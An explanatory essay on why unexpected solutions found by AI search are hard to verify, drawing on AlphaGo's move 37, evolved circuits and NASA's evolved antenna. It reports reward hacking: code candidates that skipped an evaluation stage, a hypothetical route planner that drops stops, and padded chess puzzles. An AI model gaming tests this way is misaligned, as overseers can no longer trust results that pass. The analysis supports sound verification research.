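# Why unexpected AI solutions are hard to verify, and how testing can miss their flaws

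## What makes an unexpected solution hard to check

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems solve problems by search. They generate many candidate solutions, score each one and keep the highest-scoring ones. People use these systems to play board games, speed up computer programs, design circuits and prove theorems. Because only the score determines which candidates are kept, the result need not resemble what a person would have done. Some results are therefore unexpected, meaning that a competent expert would not have proposed them and cannot immediately explain them.

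An unexpected solution may be better than anything the experts know, or it may be a mistake that happened to score well. An expert's sense of what looks right works well enough on familiar solutions, but it is a poor guide to unexpected ones. In 2016, AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, made a sound move that experts took for a mistake. More recent systems have written programs for graphics processors that ran fast only in the test that timed them.

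### Two ways for a check to fail

Suppose a courier firm wants a program that plans the daily round of a van with forty stops. The firm writes a specification, a statement of what the program should achieve, which here is the shortest possible drive. An engineer writes a second program that runs each candidate on twenty past days and adds up the kilometres. This program is the verifier, the general term for whatever accepts or rejects a solution, whether a test suite, a proof checker or a person. The firm also has the rounds that its best dispatcher drew by hand for those twenty days. These can serve as reference solutions, which are known correct answers to compare new ones with. An AI system then searches through thousands of planning programs and keeps the one with the lowest total distance.

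Suppose the winning program's round serves half of one district in the morning and the other half in the afternoon. Dispatchers finish one district before starting the next, but this round is six kilometres shorter. If the engineer has set the verifier to require an order close to the dispatcher's, the round fails. This is a false rejection, in which the verifier fails a sound solution, often because it differs from the expected one.

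Now suppose the winning program instead leaves out the two farthest stops. The total drops sharply and the program passes, because the engineer didn't think to check that the van visits every address. This is a false acceptance, a flawed solution that the verifier passes. It is also reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a gap between what the verifier checks and the intended goal. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a search that keeps programs with low totals will keep this one.

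Unfamiliarity raises the risk of both accepting a flawed solution and rejecting a good one. Engineers write tests for the mistakes people make. No dispatcher would drop two addresses from a delivery route to save fuel, so no one tests for it. People who can't fully check a solution also tend to judge it by how closely it resembles known good work, and a brilliant solution may look as unfamiliar as a broken one.

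Reward hacking like this occurs in practice. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used AI search to find faster algorithms for computer systems. When they searched for code to detect failures in a group of cooperating AI agents, some candidates skipped a stage of the evaluation and still scored highly. They also found a milder problem, overfitting. When they scored a search on a single pattern of server availability, it produced a scheduler that did worse on other workloads. They recommend more varied test sets, several measures of success, and adversarial testing, in which the tester looks for inputs that make a solution fail instead of sampling typical ones.

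The evidence that experts reject good but unfamiliar work is more mixed, and most of it comes from the review of human research. In the experiment behind *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, evaluators gave markedly lower scores to highly novel research proposals, although a little novelty raised the score. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) suggests that reviewers misread ideas from outside their own field. Misreading cannot fully explain the low scores, because evaluators in the experiment gave their lowest scores to the proposals closest to their own expertise, by a point or more on a ten-point scale. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* suggests instead that reviewers generally weigh negative information more heavily than positive, which would hurt any proposal whose weaknesses are easier to name than its strengths.

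By contrast, *Is novel research worth doing?*, which draws on peer review at 49 journals, found that reviewers did not substantially disfavour more novel papers, and that editors preferred them. Perhaps this is because finished papers, unlike proposals, come with results. In any case, a low score is a false rejection only if the work was good, and these scores alone cannot show whether it was.

### How many accepted candidates are right

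Even when a test is fairly accurate, most of the solutions that pass it can be wrong. Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidates, of which 10 are right. The test passes all 10 right ones and 2 per cent of the 990 wrong ones, which is about 20. Of the roughly 30 candidates that pass, about two-thirds are wrong.

In general, let p be the share of candidates that are right, τ the share of right candidates that pass and f the share of wrong candidates that pass. The share of passing candidates that are right is then

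τp / (τp + f(1 − p)),

which comes to 33.6 per cent for p = 0.01, τ = 1 and f = 0.02. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, calls this quantity a precision ceiling, because drawing more candidates does not raise it. If each candidate has a one in a hundred chance of being right, 100 candidates include at least one right answer 63 per cent of the time, and 1,000 candidates almost always do. But a system that picks at random among the candidates that pass submits a right answer only 32 per cent of the time with 100 candidates, and 34 per cent with 1,000. On a set of mathematics problems, Iyengar shows a similar gap with a real selection rule. A small language model produced a correct answer to 98 per cent of the problems somewhere among its many attempts, while taking the most common answer stalled near 43 per cent.

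Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied how penalties for wrong programs affect the number of attempts worth making. They drew 200 programs per task from each of several language models and submitted the first that passed the tests. A correct program earned one point and a wrong one lost between zero and eight. Even ignoring the computation used, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Tasks that need many attempts tend to be harder, and a program that passes the tests on a hard task is more likely to be wrong. If a wrong program loses more points than a correct one earns, the best number of attempts for a weak model can be zero.

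The calculation assumes that every wrong candidate has the same chance of passing. If that were true, and a second test had the same 2 per cent error rate but erred independently of the first, on average only 0.4 of the 990 wrong candidates would pass both tests, and about 96 per cent of the candidates that passed both would be right. If the second test errs on the same candidates as the first, it removes none of the wrong candidates that the first test passed.

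Real verifiers lie somewhere in between. Iyengar tested eight language models as judges of 11,015 wrong answers to competition-style mathematics problems, and at least six of the eight accepted a third of those answers. Replacing one judge's verdict with the majority of nine verdicts made the checking slightly worse, because acceptance of wrong answers rose by a larger factor (from 50.7 to 53.4 per cent) than acceptance of right ones (from 93.1 to 95.5 per cent). On graduate-level science questions the same change helped, cutting acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. More checking raises the ceiling only when it increases τ by a larger factor than f, which has to be measured for each kind of problem.

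The rate f also depends on what produces the candidates. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that pass the original tests rises from 1.5 per cent for a weak model, Vicuna-7B, to 31 per cent for a much stronger one, GPT-4o. He presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, who report that weaker models produce more false positives. Both findings can hold because Stroebl and colleagues measure something different, the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose the weak model is right 10 per cent of the time and the strong one 90 per cent. With Iyengar's rates, about 12 per cent of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, against 3 per cent of the strong model's. A passing program from the strong model is therefore more likely to be right, even though the tests are far less likely to catch that model's mistakes.

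The calculation also sets τ to 1, which assumes that no correct candidate fails. Stroebl and colleagues regard false rejection as the lesser problem, because sampling can continue until a correct answer passes. They add that a verifier might in principle reject every correct solution, and that it is unclear whether this happens in practice. If the verifier rejects whatever departs from the reference solutions, unexpected solutions will fail however many candidates are sampled, and the only correct answers to pass will be familiar ones. False rejection also does more harm when there is just one attempt. Iyengar found that an AI agent fixed 32.5 per cent of the real software faults in a benchmark with a single attempt each, but only 25.1 per cent after a language model had screened out the fixes it rated as likely to be wrong.

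### How a large search finds the gaps

Suppose next that a much better verifier passes a wrong candidate only 0.1 per cent of the time. A search through 50 wrong candidates then produces a false acceptance about 5 per cent of the time, so its users may never see one. A search through 5,000 wrong candidates produces at least one with probability 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99.3 per cent. A verifier that worked well for years on a few human proposals can therefore fail as soon as someone uses it in a large search.

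This figure depends on independence. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a more general formula for language models, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), in which the probability of failure can differ between uses, but the uses must still be independent. Five thousand small variations on one idea are not independent, and if they all pass or fail together, the chance of a false acceptance stays at 0.1 per cent.

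A verifier's gaps may be concentrated in a few tasks. If it rejects every wrong candidate on nine tasks out of ten, but accepts 1 per cent of them on the tenth, the average acceptance rate for wrong candidates is 0.1 per cent. On the tenth task, a search of 5,000 candidates will almost certainly find a wrong one that passes. On the other nine it never will, so the chance of finding one on a task picked at random is about 10 per cent.

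Other kinds of dependence between candidates make the problem worse. In the evolutionary searches that Cheng and colleagues ran, new candidates build on earlier ones that scored well. Once a candidate contains part of a loophole, its descendants inherit that part, so the 0.1 per cent figure applies only to the start of the run.

How the system chooses among the candidates that pass also matters. If it submits the highest scorer, a single false acceptance can lead it to submit a flawed solution whenever cheating scores better than honest work, as it does for the van that skips two stops. Picking the top score can still work well. In Iyengar's data, a combined score from many judges and scoring models picked a correct answer for 86 to 93 per cent of the mathematics problems, against about 81 per cent for selection by judges' verdicts. On the science questions, the combined score picked a correct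 answer only about 43 per cent of the time, less often than a single judge did.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose the courier firm corrects its verifier, runs the chosen planner on 3,000 randomly drawn days and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 0.1 per cent, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999^3000, or about 5 per cent, and a higher failure rate would make that chance even lower. The firm can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1 per cent. After n trials without a failure, this upper bound is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule when they read about operations with no complications.

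Even if a model fails at most 0.1 per cent of the time, it could still fail a thousand times in a million uses. Jones and colleagues point out that developers typically test language models on hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model gives a harmful answer, even if it did not give one in the test. They then use the ten highest estimates to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of queries. When they used 900 queries to make predictions for 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts are useful for planning, but a factor of ten is a wide margin, and the method needs a graded measure of risk that many tests do not supply.

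Both the rule of three and this forecast assume that the test inputs come from the same source as the later ones. If the firm drew its 3,000 days from quiet months, the bound does not cover December. It also does not cover addresses that a rival picks because the planner handles them badly. This limit is especially serious for an unexpected solution, because nobody yet knows which inputs are hard for it.

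The rule also fails if the search had access to the trials. If 5,000 candidate planners each fail on 0.2 per cent of days, twice the bound, each has about a 0.25 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. About a dozen will therefore pass by luck, and a search that uses those trials as its verifier will keep only those. The firm needs a hidden test, one that the system could not access or optimise against while producing its solution. Even a hidden test becomes less reliable if people use it repeatedly to choose between candidates.

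Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, object to the rule of three because it ignores what people already know. In their example, a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, so the rule gives an upper bound of 1.8 per cent on the rate of serious reactions. But the old agent caused reactions in only 0.15 per cent of patients, and someone who expected the new one to be roughly similar would arrive at an upper bound of 0.11 per cent.

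They also show that a cautious bound can mislead when it feeds into a further calculation. One of them had a newborn daughter who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder that affects one child in 250,000. Hers was the first positive result, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The probability that she had the disorder was just under 2 per cent when they used the rule-of-three bound as the false-positive rate, and about 5 per cent when they used their best estimate of that rate, so the supposedly cautious bound made the illness look less likely.

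Prior knowledge often gives reason to be more cautious about a solution that a search produced. A planner that a search selected for its low total deserves more suspicion than one that a dispatcher wrote, even if both have the same clean record. It is hard to say how much more, because there is seldom a long history of similar solutions.

### When checking is easier than finding

Some problems avoid most of these difficulties because anyone can check an answer directly. Factorising 8,633 by hand can mean trying 24 primes in order before reaching 89, but checking the answer only requires multiplying 89 by 97. For a well-chosen number with many hundreds of digits, a computer can still do the multiplication in a fraction of a second, while no published method can find the factors in any practical time. The multiplication confirms the factors even if the method that found them was strange or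 nobody understands it.

Cheng and colleagues argue that much research on the performance of computer systems can also be checked reliably. For example, an engineer can compare two load balancers, which spread requests over several servers, by measuring how evenly each spreads them and confirming that every request reaches a server. The argument is sound for such cases, but the loopholes found in their own searches show that a verifier can be unreliable even when performance is easy to measure. They also note a limit in databases, which can answer the same question through many different sequences of steps. Two versions of a sequence may agree on every test table but differ on another, and in general no procedure can establish that an arbitrary rewriting of a sequence will always give the same answer.

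That claim is hard to verify because it covers all inputs, so no number of successful tests can prove it, though a single counterexample would disprove it. In the courier problem, it is easy to check that a round visits all forty stops and to add up its length. But there are about 8 × 10^47 possible orders, too many to check one by one, so proving that no shorter round exists requires an argument that covers all of them at once.

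Formal verification supplies such arguments through machine-checked proofs that a precisely stated claim holds. Stroebl and colleagues class proof checkers as oracle verifiers, which never accept a wrong proof, and contrast them with unit tests and language-model judges. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) likewise found that software tests are less comprehensive than proof checkers and can both accept wrong solutions and reject correct ones. But a proof guarantees only the claim as stated. A correct proof that the van takes the shortest route through the stops it visits would not reveal that it visits only thirty-eight.

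With a long-term plan, it may be unclear what counts as success, and the result may arrive too late to help. In *Apodex Discovery*, a company's technical report on AI for scientific discovery, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that for many of the problems they care about, the definitive check is unavailable, delayed or only a rough proxy for the real objective. They use measurable substitutes, such as a laboratory measurement in place of a treatment's eventual benefit to patients. They also score how the system worked, for instance whether it considered alternatives and tied its claims to evidence, and they hide the outcome from the judge who does the scoring. This can expose careless work long before the outcome is known. But the judge is still comparing the work with familiar good practice, and an unexpected solution may come from an unfamiliar method.

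The first case below is a board game, where the result shows whether a solution worked. The next cases come from hardware and software, where measurements and tests serve as proxies for the goal. The last cases cover mathematics, written arguments and long-term plans, where people must judge at least part of what counts as success.

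## AlphaGo's move 37: a sound move that experts took for a mistake

The rules of Go determine who wins a game, but not which moves were good. In March 2016, AlphaGo won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game is the best-known example of an AI system making a choice that experts would have dismissed.

### The move and the first reactions

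Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A stone stays where it is unless the opponent captures it by filling every empty point next to it or its connected group. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins, after White receives 7.5 points for moving second.

Go players count lines from the edge of the board. Stones on the third line secure territory along the side, while stones on the fourth line secure it less firmly but give more support for later fighting in the centre, which players call influence. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone, on the side nearer the centre, to press the opponent towards the edge. Players normally use it against a stone on the third line. Against a fourth-line stone, the attacker has to play on the fifth line, which lets the opponent take a wider strip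 of territory along the side. Conventional teaching held that this gives away too much.

AlphaGo played Black in the second game, on 10 March. Its move 37 was a shoulder hit on the fifth line, against Lee's stone on the fourth line at the right-hand side. Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank commentating in English, put the stone on his demonstration board, then moved it because he assumed someone had entered the move wrongly. He later wrote in the American Go E-Journal that the move "really took me by surprise". Lee spent nearly 15 minutes on his reply. A speaker quoted by Google Arts & Culture said that the move "goes against all conventional teaching" and that no experienced human would have played it.

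The commentators' doubts had no effect because the result of the game served to verify the move, and Lee resigned after 211 moves. If a panel of professionals had needed to approve each move, AlphaGo might never have played move 37.

### How AlphaGo chose it

AlphaGo combined search with two neural networks. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page, a policy network selects moves and a value network predicts the winner. DeepMind first trained the system to imitate about 30 million moves from games that strong players, mostly amateurs, had played on an internet server. It then improved the system by having it play against versions of itself.

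After the match, Google put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. A speaker quoted by Google Arts & Culture attributes the figure to AlphaGo's own calculations, so it predicts how likely players like those in the training games were to choose the move and does not measure how good the move was.

The search could override such a prediction. It repeatedly extended lines of play from the current position, and at each step it followed the move with the highest value of

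Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n).

Here Q is the average estimated result of the lines already tried with the move, P is the probability the policy network assigned to the move, N is the number of lines tried from the position, n is the number of those that used the move, and c is a constant. AlphaGo estimated the result of a line by averaging the value network's prediction with the outcome of a fast, rough playout to the end of the game. When it stopped searching, it played the move it had tried most often.

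Suppose that c is 1 and that the search has tried the same favourite move, with P = 0.3, in all of its first 10,000 lines. The second term for that move has shrunk to 0.3 × 100 / 10,001, or about 0.003. For an untried move with P = 0.0001, the term is 0.0001 × 100 / 1, or 0.01. If Q is the same for both moves, the search tries the unlikely one next. If the resulting positions look good, its Q rises and the search returns to it. An interview from the University of Toronto describes the same process, in which human-like preferences guide the search at first and better outcomes override them.

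AlphaGo also chose moves by a slightly different standard from the one commentators usually apply. It maximised its probability of winning, regardless of the margin, so it would choose a 99 per cent chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80 per cent chance of winning by 20 points. Later in the same game, commentators thought its move 167 was a blatant mistake because it seemed to give Lee a chance. A move that gives up points to make a win safer will often look like a mistake to someone who is counting points.

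### What showed the move to be good

AlphaGo won the game, but the win is weak evidence about any one of its 106 moves. Suppose a sound move 37 would have left it with an 80 per cent chance of winning and a poor one with 70 per cent. The win then favours "sound" over "poor" by only 8 to 7, so an observer who began undecided should end up about 53 per cent confident that the move was sound. Detecting a difference of that size reliably by replaying the game would take about 300 games from each version of the position, and the result would apply only to players like those who replayed it.

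*Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a draft blog post from the week of the match, offers another explanation for the win. It cites an expert commentary in which Lee was ahead for several stretches after move 37. According to that account, the move hurt Lee psychologically, and he lost later, when he was short of time. But AlphaGo's own evaluation reportedly showed it with a steady advantage near the end. The draft raises the question of who besides AlphaGo could now settle the disagreement, since no human player was clearly strong enough.

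Professional analysis after the game gave reasons that a person could follow. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, connects the shoulder hit to moves 15 and 29. Move 15 was a forcing move that professionals usually save until much later. The shoulder hit and move 29 together made move 15 work, and AlphaGo eventually had ten points of territory there. This suggests that a commentator who judged the shoulder hit only by its local shape would have missed part of its purpose.

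Other professional evidence was less independent of AlphaGo. The American Go E-Journal (2016) reported in September that DeepMind had published detailed commentaries by Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten in October 2015, and two top Chinese professionals, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang. All three had access to AlphaGo's assessments from the games. If an analyst comes to like a move after seeing the program's high estimate of it, that approval is weaker evidence than an independent judgment. Professionals also began to play differently, and Zhou told Google DeepMind (2017) that players now felt no move was impossible. But players copy winners, so this change is weak evidence about any particular move.

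Stronger programs have since provided a better check. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports an analysis by KataGo, an open-source program that learned by playing itself. KataGo would have exchanged one more pair of moves before playing the same shoulder hit. A more recent KataGo network gives the move about a quarter of its total probability before any search, compared with the 1 in 10,000 figure from 2016. Its estimate of who is winning barely changes over move 37 and the next few moves. It also rates Lee's reply as fine and finds other moves for both players that are about as good.

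So the move was sound, and the commentators who took it for an error were wrong. But Google DeepMind overstated its importance by calling it "pivotal", because AlphaGo had other good moves and the balance of the game did not shift. KataGo's favorable evaluation of the move is not conclusive. Its design resembles AlphaGo's, so the two may share some errors. Still, KataGo did not learn from AlphaGo's estimates, so its evaluation is stronger evidence than AlphaGo's own.

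### Move 78 and AlphaGo's misjudgement

Three days later, in the fourth game, Lee had White and most commentators thought he was losing. At move 78 he played a wedge, a stone placed between two of AlphaGo's. Google also put the chance of this move being played at 1 in 10,000. Gu Li called it divine. AlphaGo replied badly and eventually resigned, giving Lee his only win of the match.

Lee's move was probably unsound. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reported the next day that Redmond had reviewed the game and become convinced that the move "didn't actually work". A correct reply would have left Lee behind, but AlphaGo didn't find it. In a game against one opponent, a move that provokes a losing mistake is still worth playing. Engineers usually need a stricter standard, since a bridge design has to survive every load it may meet, including loads its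 first users never put on it. By that standard, expert praise and Lee's win were misleading evidence for the move, because a better reply would have refuted it.

When AlphaGo chose its reply at move 79, it estimated its chance of winning at about 70 per cent. One loss cannot show that this estimate was wrong, because a player with a 70 per cent chance of winning loses three games in ten. If Redmond was right, AlphaGo may even have been ahead until that reply. But its estimate did not fall sharply until move 87, eight moves after the damage was done, and AlphaGo then played a series of very poor moves.

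DeepMind's team was still trying to explain the mistake the following day. One commentator suggested that the search had discarded the important line of play too early. The formula above has a similar weakness. Just as a low P delays exploration of an unusual move by AlphaGo, it can delay exploration of a strong reply by the opponent, and the search may run out of time before reaching that reply.

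In the second game AlphaGo estimated that it had a high chance of winning when human experts could not tell who was ahead, and the estimate proved right. In the fourth its estimate was also high, but it had just made a losing reply. Someone who saw only the percentages could not have told the good estimate from the bad one. DeepMind could test the estimates by collecting many positions rated at 70 per cent and counting how often AlphaGo went on to win. That would show whether the estimates were right on average, but a rare type of position in which they were badly wrong would hardly affect the count.

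### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A method called MONA trains a system to avoid moves that people cannot judge. Lisa Schut and colleagues instead tried to teach people what a system had learned, in a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They studied AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that learned chess by playing itself, without human games.

The researchers looked for concepts in the numbers that AlphaZero's network computes when it processes a position. They compared lines of play that the search rated higher with weaker lines from the same position, and looked for a consistent difference between the network's numbers for each. They treated each such difference as a candidate concept, which they could illustrate with positions where it was especially strong.

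They then discarded most of the candidate concepts. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained a weaker version of the network on positions that illustrated it and checked whether that version got better at choosing AlphaZero's moves in other positions of the same kind. They also tested whether concepts were new by comparing AlphaZero's games with human ones, and kept those that the human games captured less well.

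In the human study, four leading grandmasters first tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better at the end than at the beginning. There were few players, and each was compared only with their own earlier score, so some of the gain may have come from practice with this type of puzzle. The score also counted agreement with AlphaZero's moves, so it can show that people are able to learn the program's judgement, but it doesn't independently test whether that judgement is right.

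### Measuring counter-intuitive moves in chess

In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025) define a counter-intuitive solution as one that looks terrible at first glance, or does not come to mind at all, but is very effective. To measure this, they compare a chess engine's evaluation after a shallow search, which stands in for intuition, with its evaluation after a deep search, which stands in for the truth. Their final score depends mainly on how deep Stockfish, a leading engine, must search before it finds the solution. A smaller term lowers the score if the solution captures material, since captures are easy to notice. A position counts as a puzzle only if it also has a single winning move clearly better than the next best.

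They set the weights using 84 hand-picked positions, about half of them counter-intuitive, and tested the score on 41 others. The score ranked counter-intuitive positions higher with an average precision of 0.74, where 1 is perfect and a random order gives a little over 0.5. They then trained a model to generate puzzles using the score as a reward, which raised the share of positions that qualified from 0.22 to 2.5 per cent.

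The training also produced reward hacking. Some positions were hard for the engine only because the defender could give a series of pointless checks, which lengthen the search without making the idea harder for a person to see. Other runs repeated one high-scoring puzzle or filled the board with extra pieces. Feng and colleagues added filters for diversity and realism, and concluded that human experts still had to judge creativity.

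Eight strong players rated puzzles for counter-intuitiveness on a scale from 0 to 3. Puzzles chosen automatically by the score averaged 1.98, compared with 2.05 for puzzles from chess books and 1.70 for puzzles from online games. A set that people helped select averaged 2.12. Except for the lower average for online games, these differences are small compared with the spread in the ratings. In *Evaluating In Silico Creativity* (Veeriah, Barbero and colleagues, 2025), three noted chess authors also reviewed a booklet of the generated puzzles. They found some positions trivial or unrealistic and rarely agreed on the best ones. The one puzzle that all three admired begins by leaving both of White's active rooks open to capture so that a badly placed queen can join the attack.

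Feng and colleagues suggest that the same comparison of shallow and deep search could work for Go. The result would depend heavily on the program used. A network trained only to imitate human players would give move 37 a very low probability until a search showed its value, while the recent KataGo network favours the move before any search.

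## Machine-designed circuits, antennas and detectors

A circuit's behaviour can change with its temperature, its power supply and nearby objects, whereas a move in Go has the same effect on every board. Engineers check a circuit design by building and measuring it, or by simulating it. A measurement shows how one device behaved at the time of the test. A simulation can easily cover many conditions, but it includes only the physics that its programmers put in.

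### Thompson's tone detector

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex described a circuit that an evolutionary search had designed on a real chip. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells that a computer can reconfigure. Thompson used 100 cells, and a string of 1,800 bits determined what each one did and how it connected to its neighbours.

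The circuit received a square wave, which alternates between a high and a low voltage, at either 1,000 or 10,000 cycles a second. Its output was supposed to stay at 5 volts for one frequency and at zero for the other. An engineer would normally time the wave with a clock or with a resistor and a capacitor, but Thompson supplied neither. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds (billionths of a second), but even the faster wave takes 100,000 nanoseconds to complete a cycle. Many people thought the task was impossible.

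The search began with 50 random strings. For each one, a computer configured the chip, played ten half-second bursts of the two tones in random order and measured the average output voltage during each burst. The score was the difference between the average voltages for the two tones. The computer then copied the best string into the next generation and produced the other 49 by combining high-scoring strings and flipping two or three bits in each. Over 5,000 generations it ran about 250,000 five-second tests, which took two to three weeks. It tried only a tiny fraction of the roughly 10^542 possible strings.

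Thompson had to correct the score because it rewarded useless circuits that simply connected their input to their output. Their average readings differed by less than 1 per cent between the two tones, but that was enough for the search to get stuck on them. He therefore scaled the readings so that these circuits scored zero. He had also tried a cruder score that registered only whether the output was above or below a threshold, but it failed, apparently because it did not reward small improvements.

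By about generation 4,100, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, an instrument that displays voltage over time. The circuit also worked for tones it had not received before. Its output stayed at 5 volts for tones of 4,500 cycles a second or more, and at zero for tones of 1,600 or fewer.

### Unconnected cells and a change of temperature

Thompson froze the cells one at a time at a constant output to find out which ones the circuit needed, and left each one frozen if the score didn't fall. He ended up with 32 cells that he could not freeze without lowering the score. Some of these had no connected path to the circuit's output. Freezing one of them severely disrupted the circuit, even though no other cell used its output. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the shared power wiring or through electromagnetic coupling. They look redundant on a circuit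 diagram, so an engineer who removed them to simplify the design would have broken the circuit.

Thompson's procedure could also miss small effects. Freezing a single cell in one corner of the circuit lowered the score too little to detect, but freezing all the cells there lowered it obviously. He had to watch the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time to catch the occasional stray pulse.

Later probing explained only part of how the circuit timed its input. While the input was high, none of the signals the investigators could observe inside the circuit changed. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input falling, the output had settled on the right answer, as if something had recorded how long the pulse lasted. A slow build-up of charge somewhere in the chip may be responsible, but neither a simulation nor a copy made from separate chips reproduced the effect.

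During the search, the chip's temperature stayed within five degrees of 31 °C. Thompson then warmed it to 43 °C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. At 43 °C, the output for the faster tone kept dropping briefly to zero, and at 23.5 °C, the output for the slower tone kept jumping briefly to 5 volts.

Thompson also loaded the final circuits into a different region of the same chip, with nominally identical cells. The best circuit's score fell by about 7 per cent. Another circuit from the same generation came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations, or about seven hours of testing, restored perfect behaviour. But when he moved the new circuits back to the original region, the best of them lost performance again, because the search had fitted it to the region where it was scored.

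Whether this counts as a false acceptance depends on the specification. The circuit passed its tests at the temperatures it had been exposed to, and Thompson argued that nobody could reasonably expect more of it. But a manufacturer who wanted to sell thousands of copies would need a stricter specification.

### An oscillator that turned out to be a radio

Paul Layzell, who also worked at Sussex, built a board on which a search could connect transistors through programmable switches. He wanted an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regularly repeating signal, with a frequency of 25,000 cycles a second and no capacitors. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), give the score as

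a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|).

Here a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency over 20 samples, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies among those samples, f_target is 25,000 and k is a constant. The ratio rewards a steady frequency, and the last term is largest when the frequency matches the target. The term a rewards a strong output even if it is only noise. Layzell added it because networks of transistors almost never oscillate by chance, so a score for oscillation alone gave the search no starting point.

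He had anticipated one way a circuit could score without oscillating. It could pick up the 50-cycle-a-second hum of British mains electricity from its surroundings, so he gave no credit for frequencies at or below 60 cycles a second.

Half of the 20 runs produced genuine oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed only weak signals with a rapidly fluctuating frequency. These circuits had apparently amplified radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, using the metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. The 20 samples covered only two thousandths of a second, and the radio signals were steady enough for that long to score well. The precaution against mains hum didn't help, because it excluded only low frequencies.

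Even the real oscillators could depend on their surroundings. Some stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Reloading their designs made them work again, whether the iron was on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order. In earlier experiments, Layzell found circuits that worked only while the oscilloscope measuring them was plugged in, because it gave current a path to ground. No test with that oscilloscope plugged in could have revealed the fault.

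Bird and Layzell regard the radio as a success of a different sort, because the search produced a sensor that nobody had specified. They argue that a simulation could not have done this, since its programmers must decide in advance which signals exist and how a circuit can respond to them. This restriction also makes simulation less useful for checking a finished circuit. If the simulated laboratory contains no computers, the search has no radio waves to exploit, but testers also cannot discover that a real computer will interfere with the circuit. Bird and Layzell describe a simulation of the evolved oscillators that included all the stray capacitance they expected in the hardware, yet the simulated circuits did not oscillate.

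### NASA's bent-wire antenna

The three satellites of NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission, each about half a metre across, studied how solar activity affects the Earth's magnetic field. Linden, Hornby and colleagues used an evolutionary search to design an antenna for them. The search built each candidate from simple instructions, such as adding a length of wire or turning about one of three axes. A simulator then calculated how the candidate would radiate.

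The final antenna was a single wire with several bends at irregular angles, like a bent paper clip. The score measured only electrical performance, so it did not favour the symmetrical shapes that human designers tend to use. The mission's contractor, by contrast, had designed a quadrifilar helix, in which four wires wind around a common axis.

The specification was unusually complete. An antenna's gain is its signal strength in a given direction relative to an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions. At first, the mission required a gain at least equal to the ideal antenna's at every compass bearing, for angles between 40 and 80 degrees from the vertical. No more than about 0.8 per cent of the power could reflect back from the antenna's connection at the transmitting frequency, and no more than about 4 per cent at the receiving frequency. The antenna had to weigh less than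 165 grams and fit inside a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and wide.

The requirements changed while the first evolved antenna was going through flight qualification, the tests that hardware must pass before launch. A lower orbit meant the satellites also needed coverage within 40 degrees of the vertical, with a gain of at least about a third of the ideal antenna's. The first design had four identical arms, and their symmetry cancelled the signal straight up. This was harmless under the old requirements but ruled the antenna out for the new orbit. Linden and colleagues changed the score, restricted the search to a single arm and had a new prototype within a month. They also excluded branching wires, which were hard to make as precisely as the simulated design required.

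The new antenna met the requirements when tested at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in a chamber whose walls absorb radio waves. *Human-competitive evolved antennas* (Lohn, Hornby and Linden, 2008) reports that three copies flew successfully between 22 March and 30 June 2006.

It is less clear how much better the evolved antenna was than the contractor's. Lohn and colleagues call the two comparable in performance. In a 2004 award entry, Lohn, Hornby and Linden say the same, but add that the contractor's antenna did not meet the mission requirements and theirs did. Linden and colleagues measured pairs of antennas on a model of the satellite and report an efficiency of 38 per cent for two of the contractor's antennas, 80 per cent for one of each and 93 per cent for two evolved ones. All these comparisons come from the evolved antenna's designers. However, the mission needed an antenna that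 met its requirements, and the chamber test could establish that without a comparison.

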